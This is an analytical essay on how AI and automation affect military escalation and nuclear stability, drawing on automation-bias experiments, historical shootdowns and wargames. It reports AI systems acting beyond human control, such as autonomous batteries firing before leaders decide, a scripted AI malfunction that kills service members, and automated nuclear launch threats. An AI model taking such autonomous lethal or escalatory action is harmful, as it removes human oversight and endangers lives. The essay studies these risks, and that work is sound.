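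The crash is good evidence that automated systems can do serious damage before people understand what is happening, but weaker evidence that machines will drive one another into a spiral. *Preventing a flash war* calls high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, the primary drivers of the crash. But in *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined transaction records from that day and the three days before it, and found that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. A 2014 version of the study concludes that the traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The closest military equivalent might therefore be a government deliberately ordering a large move, with fast systems then making its effects worse.

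A stock market also has an authority that can halt trading for everyone at once. In June 2010, US regulators approved a rule that halts trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Nobody can order Blue's and Red's weapons to pause together. The writers who propose such "circuit breakers" for the battlefield acknowledge this and say that states would have to create them by treaty.

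Trading programs were allowed to buy and sell without human approval, but most weapons aren't allowed to fire without it. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that automated engagement was limited in 2021 to a few areas, such as defending ships, bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles. Two automated systems of this kind could plausibly get into a rapid exchange of fire, but a war also needs troops, ammunition and further orders over hours or days, and leaders could stop it at many points.

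In other respects a flash war would be worse than a crash. Share prices can recover the same afternoon, but deaths in an eight-second exchange of fire can't be undone, and the victims' government will come under pressure to respond. Armies also try to deceive each other's software, and they are far less regulated than a stock exchange. A human takeover wouldn't necessarily help, since *Preventing a flash war* says that human investors deepened the 2010 crash by selling in alarm. The more believable danger is a skirmish that machines finish in seconds, leaving two angry governments to decide what to do next.

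### Are accidental wars rare?

CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an extract from a Foreign Affairs article, argues that governments in a crisis usually find a way to avoid war. Few wars have broken out without leaders' authorisation, and rivals often look for ways to lower the tension. In 1962 American leaders held back after Soviet troops shot down one of their spy planes over Cuba. In January 2024 an Iranian-backed drone attack killed three American soldiers without starting a war between Washington and Tehran. Iran's large drone and missile attack on Israel that April did not lead to full-scale war either.

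This is a serious objection to the idea that AI will lead governments into wars that nobody chose. One exchange of fire rarely forces leaders into a war they want to avoid. The American war with Iran in 2026 also fits the argument. Both sides used AI heavily, but AI Frontiers reports that nobody has linked the decision to go to war to the dangers that worry researchers of nuclear AI.

However, a leader can authorise a war because of a mistake. The escalation in Korea in 1950 was inadvertent even though leaders on both sides ordered their troops forward. AI could cause the same kind of error by giving a leader a false picture and little time to question it. Historians would then record the war as deliberate rather than accidental.

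The examples of restraint also come from crises in which leaders had time to think. The loss of one spy plane did not force the American president to reply within minutes. If restraint depends on having that time, these examples may be a poor guide to faster crises.

The record is also short. Suppose the world had been through thirty serious crises and none had led to an accidental war. If the true risk were 9.5 per cent per crisis, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no accidental wars (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Thirty safe outcomes therefore can't rule out a risk of nearly one in ten. Accidental wars would still be rare at that level of risk, but it would be far too high where the war might be nuclear.

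### When AI buys time

Earlier detection lengthens the window. If AI finds Red's launchers 5 minutes sooner, the 15-minute window becomes 20, and Blue's minister has 14 minutes instead of 9. Horowitz argues that in nuclear early warning, software that recognises a missile launch faster could give leaders back some of the time that faster missiles take away. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive judgement and slower, deliberate reasoning, and suggests that leaders are more likely to reason deliberately if they have a few more minutes.

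Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, supports this view in a paper for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable. American early warning systems already use highly automated processing of infrared and radar data. AI could compare new data with records of earlier missile launches and quickly add intelligence about how ready the other side's nuclear forces are. Long accepts that AI might raise a false alarm, but thinks the added risk is probably modest compared with the risk in the current system.

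Horowitz is more worried about the data. Nobody has a large set of data from real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train the software on simulated ones. An enemy might also hack or fool the software. The two disagree less than it may seem, because records of test launches can teach a program what a missile looks like in flight, but not how an actual attack would begin or how an enemy would try to disguise it. AI could therefore be good at detecting a launch but poor at judging whether a war has started.

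In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm to his superiors as a fault. Machine learning played no part in that false alarm, but it shows why minutes gained through faster detection are most useful if someone uses them to question the warning. An earlier alarm usually rests on less evidence. If the software gives Blue 5 more minutes but the staff need them to confirm the detection, the minister has no extra time to decide.

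### The 2026 debate on strategic stability

Scholars discuss this problem as one of strategic stability. In *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) define strategic stability as a situation in which rivals deter each other and neither has a rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use. They think new technologies are undermining the assumptions behind it. Their essay introduces a roundtable in *Strategic Stability* (2026), an issue of Texas National Security Review that also includes Horowitz's article.

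Horowitz expects the effect of AI to depend mainly on how much a state trusts its second-strike capability. A government sure it could retaliate after an attack has little reason to accept unreliable software in return for speed, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first strike has more reason to automate. Such a government might adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack, before anything lands) or give commanders advance permission to fire. Horowitz names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might find automation more tempting. He says there is not yet enough evidence to settle the dispute.

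AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because political leaders will not give up the most important decision of their lives. The United States and China agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Long's paper describes a counterexample, the semi-automated Perimetr system built by the Soviet Union. Once activated, and under certain conditions, it would enable a nuclear launch without further action by the leadership. Long attributes this to the lack of a clear line of succession and of trust between civilian leaders and the military. Horowitz notes that experts still disagree about how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

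Such a system might even give leaders more time, because they have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning if they know that retaliation will follow their deaths. But it could also start a nuclear war over a false reading if the leadership had activated it and then lost contact with its forces.

In February 2026, the Federation of American Scientists held a roundtable with more than 60 people from government, industry and research. They disagreed on whether AI would make nuclear weapons safer or more dangerous. Their most consistent concern was that faster systems can leave less time for judgement, communication and correction. The federation's report contrasts this concern with the Pentagon's AI strategy, which treats the adoption of AI as a race.

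For now, AI is changing conventional forces faster than nuclear ones. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Changes in conventional forces could still affect nuclear decisions. Horowitz describes the fear that a state might lose a conventional war so quickly that its leaders have no time for a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons. He also gives the opposing view, that nuclear powers already plan for conventional defeat and for decisions under pressure. Those plans are harder to rely on if conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communication lines, because a conventional strike on these could look like preparation for a nuclear one. A government that expects such a strike may authorise its commanders in advance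 to launch nuclear weapons without further approval, and faster staff work in the capital would then not slow the decision.

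## How people respond to machine advice under pressure

Suppose Blue's rules say that only the defence minister can order the battery to fire. Her software marks an aircraft as hostile and recommends shooting, and she has ninety seconds to decide. The rule determines who gives the order, but not how much she judges for herself. She could ask where the identification came from or just approve the recommendation.

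Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that leaders who formally control nuclear weapons may endorse computer outputs they can't understand or check. They also expect government agencies to run separate AI systems, so a leader might receive several conflicting machine assessments in the same crisis. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes a more ordinary change, in which people leave technical details to software so that they have more time for larger choices. A minister who no longer sees those details can't correct any mistakes in them.

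### Wrong advice, missing alerts and good advice ignored

Automation bias can lead people to accept wrong advice. For example, Blue's software labels a rescue drone hostile, and the minister approves the shot even though the coastguard has told her about a search. Researchers call this an error of commission. In an error of omission, people miss something because the software didn't flag it. For example, nobody might look at a second aircraft if no alert sounds for it.

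Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a program's advice even when it is more reliable than the alternative. This can also cause escalation. The software might correctly identify the rescue drone, but a minister who is sure that Red is attacking might have it shot down anyway.

General suspicion of software is a poor remedy for automation bias, because distrust helps only if people can tell which outputs deserve it. If software correctly labels 90 of 100 aircraft as friendly or hostile, an officer who accepts every label makes 10 mistakes. An officer who overrules 30 labels at random will, on average, reverse 27 correct labels and 3 wrong ones, and so make 34 mistakes.

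### An aircraft test in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults from the general public in the United States, Russia, China and six other countries. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer.

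In most rounds, an adviser then suggested an identification, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. How much they relied on the AI depended partly on their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those in the middle and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to people who know a little about AI overestimating how well they understand it.

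The advice was sometimes right, so switching was not necessarily a mistake, and the curve shows how much people relied on AI rather than how well they used it. Accuracy is a more direct measure of how well they used it. Among participants who had done badly in practice, accuracy after AI advice rose with their background in AI, from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent. But few people were near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the roughly 9,000 answered both AI knowledge questions correctly.

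Participants switched about 3 or 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time and a less visible aircraft, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Among trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

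The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Both figures may be too high. The cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519), so it seems to include rounds where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer was counted as rejecting the advice. The figures for following wrong advice don't have this problem, because they count only people who switched.

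Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. The "tested" adviser was no more accurate, because Kahn and colleagues assigned right and wrong advice at random. They see the difference as well-judged trust, but the cadets were trusting a description. A real headquarters may also have only a description when a new tool arrives.

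A larger military experiment found that participants distrusted machine advice. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed.

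The study found no automation bias. Participants approved fewer strikes, but whether they judged them better depends on which ones they refused. The extra detail may have helped participants check the recommendation or just made it more persuasive, although according to the abstract it encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into one experiment.

In an Australian study, the advice seemed to make no difference. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The cadets had to decide whether to shoot, using a mouse to control a simulated gun. Some films had correct AI-style labels on people and objects, some had wrong labels and some had none.

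The labels had no statistically significant effect. In one set of films, the cadets made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera instead of a rifle, and correct labels didn't significantly reduce those mistakes. The researchers had warned participants that labels could be wrong, which may explain why the cadets ignored them. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

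These studies don't isolate the effect of time pressure. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) does, but in a medical experiment where participants judged pathology images. It found that time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent but made its effects more severe, because participants gave the AI's suggestions more weight. AI assistance also seemed to reduce the general drop in performance when time was short. A minister short of time might likewise benefit more from good advice but also be harmed more by bad advice.

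There is less evidence on senior officers. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but it measured their trust in hypothetical AI systems, not what they did with advice. LLMs raise a further problem because they can generate arguments for their answers. The Snow Globe game had six players, far too few to show how officers would treat a fluent but wrong recommendation.

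### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) documents the official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty.

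The inquiry found that the crew had misinterpreted data from the ship's Aegis defence system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The airliner was climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew concluded that it was descending towards them at fighter speed.

A change of track number added to the confusion. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that Captain Will Rogers asked for an update on track 4474, the number he had for the airliner. By then, the computer had matched the airliner to a track from another American ship, USS Sides, renumbered it 4131, and given 4474 to a US Navy jet. Rogers was correctly told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, but the report described the jet, not the airliner.

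The captain of Sides had correctly judged the contact to be an airliner. He didn't tell the captain of Vincennes, because he assumed that ship's Aegis radar gave a better picture than his own.

Kahn and colleagues cite the disaster as an example of algorithm aversion, saying the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. According to the inquiry's reported findings, however, the crew misread correct data. A display that clearly showed "climbing", or warned that a track number had changed, might have helped. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised psychological testing for Aegis operators and changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

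The crew also had very little time. The airliner was nine miles away when the missiles hit it, a distance an aircraft flying at 360 knots covers in about a minute and a half. But the false account persisted after the emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Admiral William Crowe, America's highest-ranking officer, at first said publicly that the plane had been diving outside its normal corridor. In a tenser crisis, leaders might have based their next move on that account.

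The case is a poor guide to how people would treat a modern AI system. Aegis gave the crew data, not a written argument for shooting. A modern program might have detected that the report didn't match the airliner's track. It might also have labelled the plane hostile because it had taken off from an airfield that military aircraft also used.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that three aircrew died, and that another American fighter bombed a Patriot radar after the system mistakenly tracked the plane. The Patriots also appear to have destroyed nine Iraqi missiles, which would mean that two of eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. The Army Research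 Laboratory gives the same rate.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, investigated and found that the operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that "operators were trained to trust the system's software", as quoted in MIT Technology Review. The board thought this design would be necessary against heavy missile attacks, when crews have little time to consider each target. When missiles were few and friendly aircraft were overhead, crews needed to question the software more often.

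Their training had prepared them poorly for that. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had "atrophied".

Even a more sceptical crew might have struggled. SpaceNews reports that the identification systems performed poorly and that the Patriots couldn't combine their radar data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the board was puzzled that the military had never properly fixed this known weakness. So the shootdowns are evidence of bad equipment and procedures as well as automation bias. CNAS (2017) calls their causes "a complex mix of human and machine failures".

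Patriot's software followed rules that engineers had written, whereas much modern AI learns from examples and may fail on different targets, so we can't use the 18 per cent rate to estimate how often such a system would be wrong. The warning about training is easier to apply to modern AI, because any crew can lose a skill that it leaves to software.

### Do experienced users learn when to distrust a system?

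Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a strong background in AI to know when to use its advice and when to question it. The improved accuracy among their weaker participants and the cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice both support this. After the Patriot shootdowns, an Army Research Laboratory team recommended more expert crews and more effective operator control, according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

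But the cadets' advantage may not come from knowing about AI. When Kahn and colleagues accounted for whether a participant was a cadet, background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice. The difference might come from military training or from the kind of person who goes to West Point. The cadets also had not worked for long with the particular adviser in the test.

Long experience with a good system can make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. If Blue's software makes one mistake in 500 alerts and an officer handles 20 alerts a year, she will see a mistake once every 25 years on average. Her knowledge of one version's faults may also soon be out of date under the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models.

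The evidence is stronger for practising the task itself. In the nine-country test, people who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. Confidence in their own skill could also have made the first group ignore good advice. An officer who has practised identifying aircraft without the software, and has seen examples of its mistakes, at least has some basis for judging its answer.

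### What the list leaves out

Advice can also narrow a decision before anyone makes it. Suppose Blue's software drafts twelve responses to Red's launchers and shows the minister the top three: fire on the launchers, jam Red's radar, or add a second battery. A phone call to Red's capital ranks ninth because the software scores plans on speed and losses. Waiting isn't among the twelve because it needs no orders. The minister chooses the second battery, the mildest option on her screen, and believes she has shown restraint.

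The order in which plans are listed also matters when time is short. If a commander has two minutes and each plan takes a minute to read, she won't reach the third. If she settles on the first plans she sees, her choice depends on how they were ranked.

A short list of options can still help. Erskine and Miller report the researcher Karina Vold's argument that AI could improve commanders' reasoning by limiting and ranking their options, and by reducing the effects of fatigue and emotion. A minister with two minutes to decide can't use twelve plans, but whether three would help her depends on how the software chose them.

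Long target lists create a different pressure. Shereshevsky notes that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and that armies have held back partly because they lacked the capacity to attack everything. A human process might find 100 lawful targets in a year, and an AI system 50 in a day. An officer reviewing those 50 in an eight-hour shift would have less than ten minutes for each. The officer would decide whether to strike each target, with no point in the review for deciding whether to stop.

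Shereshevsky argues that this could push armies closer to the legal limit of destruction, but says the argument is theoretical. Even without AI, armies in a bitter war might attack as many targets as they could find.

Listing "wait" as an option might make restraint easier. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame others less for harmful inaction than for equally harmful action. But the public may blame a minister who waits and then loses a battery more than this research suggests.

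The aircraft and film experiments also limited what people could choose. Horowitz and Kahn's participants had to call each aircraft friendly or hostile, and could not answer that they were unsure. In the Australian test, cadets could hold fire by letting the film run. Because neither experiment varied the options, they don't show how often people would choose to wait if the software offered that choice.

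## What wargames with human players have found

Researchers have used wargames to put people into crises that involve AI or automated weapons. The enemy in a wargame reacts, whereas in many experiments on machine advice it is a picture on a screen. The results of these games seem to conflict. In one game, fast machines caused escalation, while in another, players feared nuclear war about equally whether or not they knew what a rival's AI could do.

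### How one game changed beliefs about limited nuclear war

In June 1983 the US military simulated a war between NATO and the Soviet Union in a top-secret game called Proud Prophet. The game shows how much a wargame can change what leaders believe about escalation, though it did not involve AI.

War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy* reports that several hundred people took part and that the main phase ran around the clock for 12 days. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions through two stand-ins. The economist Thomas Schelling, who had suggested the game, ran the control team. Blue's players followed NATO's existing doctrine and a modified version of the real American plan for nuclear war. Red's players, who included Pentagon staff and intelligence analysts, followed Soviet war plans as American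 experts understood them.

The game began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, and NATO needed four days to establish who was responsible. Soviet forces then attacked and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery shells. American planners had assumed that the Soviet Union would accept a ceasefire after such a strike, but the Soviet side fired nuclear weapons back. Both sides moved on to larger weapons. They used a hotline to explain their actions, but neither trusted the other. In the end Weinberger ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and the game's death toll reached half a billion.

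Paul Bracken, the game's chronicler, says Weinberger and Vessey afterwards threw out several strategic ideas, including launch on warning and the early use of nuclear weapons. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, credits the game with helping move American policy away from the belief that leaders could control nuclear escalation. It is hard to check how much of that change was due to Proud Prophet, because the Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted version of the official report, and War Room's account relies mainly on Bracken, one other participant and a newspaper article.

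The game also can't show what Soviet leaders would have done, because the players who fired back were Americans acting on an American reading of Soviet plans. War Room concludes that the US participants misunderstood Soviet doctrine, but the game might only show that one group of American experts disagreed with another. A single game also can't establish how likely an outcome is. War Room mentions games in 2004 and 2018 with similar outcomes, which makes a fluke less likely, but the games could all be wrong in the same way if they shared a mistaken assumption about the enemy.

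The designers had written the scenario to include issues that interested Weinberger, according to the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University that keeps an archive of wargames. The game therefore addressed questions he had already asked, which may be why he took the results seriously. A single game showed him that the plan depended on the enemy agreeing to stop. The official report also found that signals one side thought simple and clear were hard for the other to understand. Later games tested what happens when machines send or receive some of those signals.

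### Machines that act before leaders do

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes an exploratory wargame about a conventional conflict in which both people and autonomous systems could act. Players chose how much their systems could do without human approval, and they used these settings to show resolve. In the river crisis, Blue might switch its battery to automatic fire and announce the change to convince Red that another drone attack would bring an immediate response.

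The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. This could happen partly because governments use weapon settings as signals. A government that switches its weapons to automatic makes its threat more believable because it gives up the chance to change its mind. If Red then sends a drone across the river by mistake, Blue's battery responds before Blue's leaders can decide to overlook it. The signal may not even get through, since Red can't see from its bank whether the battery is on automatic or waiting for orders, and has to believe Blue's announcement.

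RAND's game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, although switching to uncrewed forces did not necessarily look like a weaker commitment. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting the signals that deterrence depends on, especially those meant to de-escalate. If that is right, a Red commander who pulls his launchers back 500 metres as a gesture might achieve nothing, because Blue's software still detects launchers in range.

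To show that the machines' speed caused the outcome, a researcher would need to run the same crisis again with slower machines. Someone also has to decide how quickly the imaginary weapons react and to what, and in a game about speed that decision largely determines the result.

### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, complained that warnings about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and wargames that illustrated an argument without testing it. Wanting a stricter test, CSIS held two tabletop exercises in early 2023, described in *Algorithmic Stability*, with 29 players who each had at least ten years' experience in national security.

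The players led Green State, which had promised to defend its ally Orange State. Purple State, a rival of Green's, claimed some of Orange's waters. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS split the players into two groups at random and gave them identical information except for one intelligence estimate. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its forces and government, while the other knew only that Purple had done so.

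Neither group knew that CSIS had scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis would get worse whatever the players did. In the first round, the dispute was still peaceful, and each player picked three responses from 24 options, ranging from diplomacy and sanctions to military moves. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at military bases in Orange and killed four Green advisers. In the third, Purple struck targets across the region, including Green's early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

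In both later rounds, players rated from 1 to 6 the risk that their own response would lead to nuclear escalation. The groups did not differ significantly in these ratings, in the overall force of their first responses, or in which parts of Purple's military network they chose to attack.

A significant difference did appear in the third round. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, hoping to leave both Purple's leaders and its software a way out. Those who didn't know chose heavier conventional attacks, which they described as "escalating to de-escalate". The same idea, that a hard enough blow would persuade the enemy to stop, had failed with nuclear weapons in Proud Prophet. The players who didn't know about the AI had also been more inclined to probe in the first round, when 60 per cent of their choices were of medium strength, compared with 36 per cent in the other group.

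In discussion, both groups wanted more surveillance of Purple, though some players worried that Purple's warning software would classify the extra aircraft as preparations to attack. Others feared that cutting Purple's communications would make its AI more dangerous, because the software would keep generating advice from old data.

CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to be stabilising as destabilising. This conclusion goes further than the experiment allows, because both groups faced a rival with AI. The game tested the effect of not knowing how a rival uses AI. Testing the effect of AI itself would require a third group facing a rival without it, and CSIS recommends that future games include such a group.

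With so few players, the lack of other clear differences between the groups doesn't prove much either. If 30 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other had feared a nuclear attack, a standard statistical test with about 15 people in each group would miss that difference more often than not. The one clear difference, the heavier strikes, could also be due to chance. CSIS compared the groups in about six ways. If their knowledge of AI had made no difference, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5 per cent threshold would be about 26 per cent (1 − 0.95⁶), assuming independent comparisons. The heavier strikes are still a good reason to repeat the experiment with more people.

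### When a defensive AI kills someone

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the Hoover Institution's wargaming programme, has run a series of games in which the players' own side has the AI. The Hoover Institution's briefing for one of them, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), describes an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait, surrounded by small boats of China's maritime militia. The boats keep coming dangerously close, and the crews are struggling to keep track of them all. The group's commander asks for permission to turn on an AI system that coordinates the defences of every ship. The system can fire with or without human approval, and is 25 to 30 per cent more effective without it.

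The players are deputies of cabinet members and other senior officials, and must advise the president. He has given them three priorities, in order: protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalating the crisis.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security specialists, playing in 48 teams, with those of LLMs. Some teams learned that the AI in the game had judged threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests, and others that it had done so in 95 to 99 per cent. The researchers also varied how well the crew had trained with it. Neither change had a statistically detectable effect on the teams' recommendations.

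This is surprising, since a system that is wrong three times in ten seems far more dangerous than one that is wrong once in a hundred. Perhaps the players considered even the better system too risky in such crowded waters. A system that is right 95 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 20 independent judgements (1 − 0.95²⁰). Teams that wanted a person to approve every shot may also have cared less about accuracy. It is also possible that accuracy did have an effect, but one too small to detect with about 24 teams at each accuracy level.

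In the second move, the president has turned the system on regardless of the teams' advice, and it has killed Chinese militia members. Some teams now learned that China was calling for calm, others that it was claiming control of the sea and air around Taiwan. This difference did change their responses. Comparing its effect with that of the information about the AI is a little unfair, because a rival's claim to Taiwan's airspace will affect a discussion more than a percentage on a slide.

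The probability of an aggressive choice in the second move was 94 per cent after an aggressive choice in the first and 65 per cent after a de-escalatory one. The second figure is less alarming than it looks, because Lamparth and colleagues classed every option in the second move as aggressive except diplomacy and economic incentives. Even gathering foreign intelligence or acting to preserve the status quo counted as aggressive. The researchers acknowledge that this classification is subjective and use it only to compare groups of players.

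The Vox journalist Joshua Keating took part in a version of the game in autumn 2025 and described it in *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026). This time the players, a mix of political staffers and China specialists in Washington, acted as China's military leadership. Their AI had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Keating's team chose to use it but required human approval before it fired. The AI still malfunctioned and killed American service members, and the United States moved closer to a formal alliance with Taiwan. Every team in the session insisted on human approval and kept that requirement as the crisis got worse.

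The accident was scripted in both versions, so the games can't show how likely such an accident is or whether human approval would prevent it. They do show how people respond to one. The teams in Keating's session were cautious, which is encouraging, but they were again Americans guessing how an adversary would think.

### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government could also use automation to frighten its opponent. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) starts from the game of chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it, because only the other driver can then avoid the crash. An opponent may similarly doubt a leader's threat of a nuclear strike, since carrying it out could destroy both countries. A computer wouldn't take that destruction into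 account unless someone programmed it to.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with a survey experiment rather than a wargame. Respondents read about one situation, and nobody reacted to their answers. They surveyed British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia and warns NATO countries not to give certain kinds of military help. Some respondents read a vague threat, others an explicit threat that people would carry out a nuclear strike, and others a threat that an automated system would launch one.

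Respondents found explicit threats more believable than vague ones and were more willing to give in to them. All three samples gave at least some evidence that automating a threat made it even more believable or effective, but Schwartz and Horowitz call this evidence somewhat inconsistent. Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought an automated system was more likely to cause an accidental nuclear strike. Compared with a vague threat, an automated one also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament, so Russia might win the crisis but then face a better-armed NATO.

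A threat that works more often can still make nuclear war more likely. In an invented example, if an ordinary nuclear threat makes NATO back down 60 per cent of the time, and Russia fires in 5 per cent of the remaining cases, the overall risk of a nuclear strike is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2 per cent. If an automated threat works 70 per cent of the time, but the machine fires in 30 per cent of the remaining cases, the risk is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. The experiment measured what people believed about the threat, not what would happen if they ignored it. Schwartz and Horowitz say states should not adopt such systems.

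An enemy could also try to hack an automated launch system. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a series of wargame experiments that Schneider and two colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics from around the world. Some groups had a way to exploit a weakness in their rival's nuclear command network, and in one scenario between 11 and 21 per cent of these groups launched a nuclear attack.

### Why the findings differ

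These studies gave AI very different jobs, and they measured different things.

| Subject | What the machine did | What researchers looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast autonomous forces | Acted in the conflict | Events in the game | Inadvertent escalation |
| A rival's AI | Helped the rival make decisions | Players' estimates of nuclear risk and their choice of response | No clear difference in estimated risk, but heavier conventional strikes when the AI was unknown |
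| Defensive AI at sea | Chose targets and could fire | Teams' recommendations | No clear effect of accuracy or training, but an effect of China's attitude |
| Automated nuclear threats | Would launch if NATO crossed a line | Respondents' views of the threat | Some sign that automation made threats more believable |

The RAND and CSIS games probably reached different findings largely because they used different kinds of AI. RAND's machines could act on their own, so they could move faster than the players could respond. In the CSIS game, Purple's AI supported people, and the players generally assumed that human leaders remained in charge on both sides, which makes AI's speed much less likely to cause harm.

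How a study measures escalation may matter just as much. CSIS asked players to estimate how risky their own responses were, but such estimates are a poor way to detect inadvertent escalation, because players don't expect it. In the river crisis, Blue's players would have given their air-defence battery a very low risk score. RAND looked at what happened in the game, where such mistakes can show up.

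The scenario could also have contributed, because Green and Purple both had nuclear forces that could survive an attack, which should make leaders less anxious to act early. It is harder to tell whether the players made a difference, because CSIS's veterans and RAND's players did not play the same game. The British survey compared politicians with the public and found that they disagreed about accidents. CSIS says it would like to include more players from outside the United States.

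The CSIS and Hoover games produced fairly consistent findings on how players respond to a rival. In one, teams' choices changed with China's aims but not with the accuracy of their own AI. In the other, players struck harder when they couldn't tell how Purple's AI worked. Both results suggest that players were responding to what they thought the other side intended. If so, AI could cause trouble by making a rival's intentions harder to judge, even when the software works perfectly.

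### How far to trust the games

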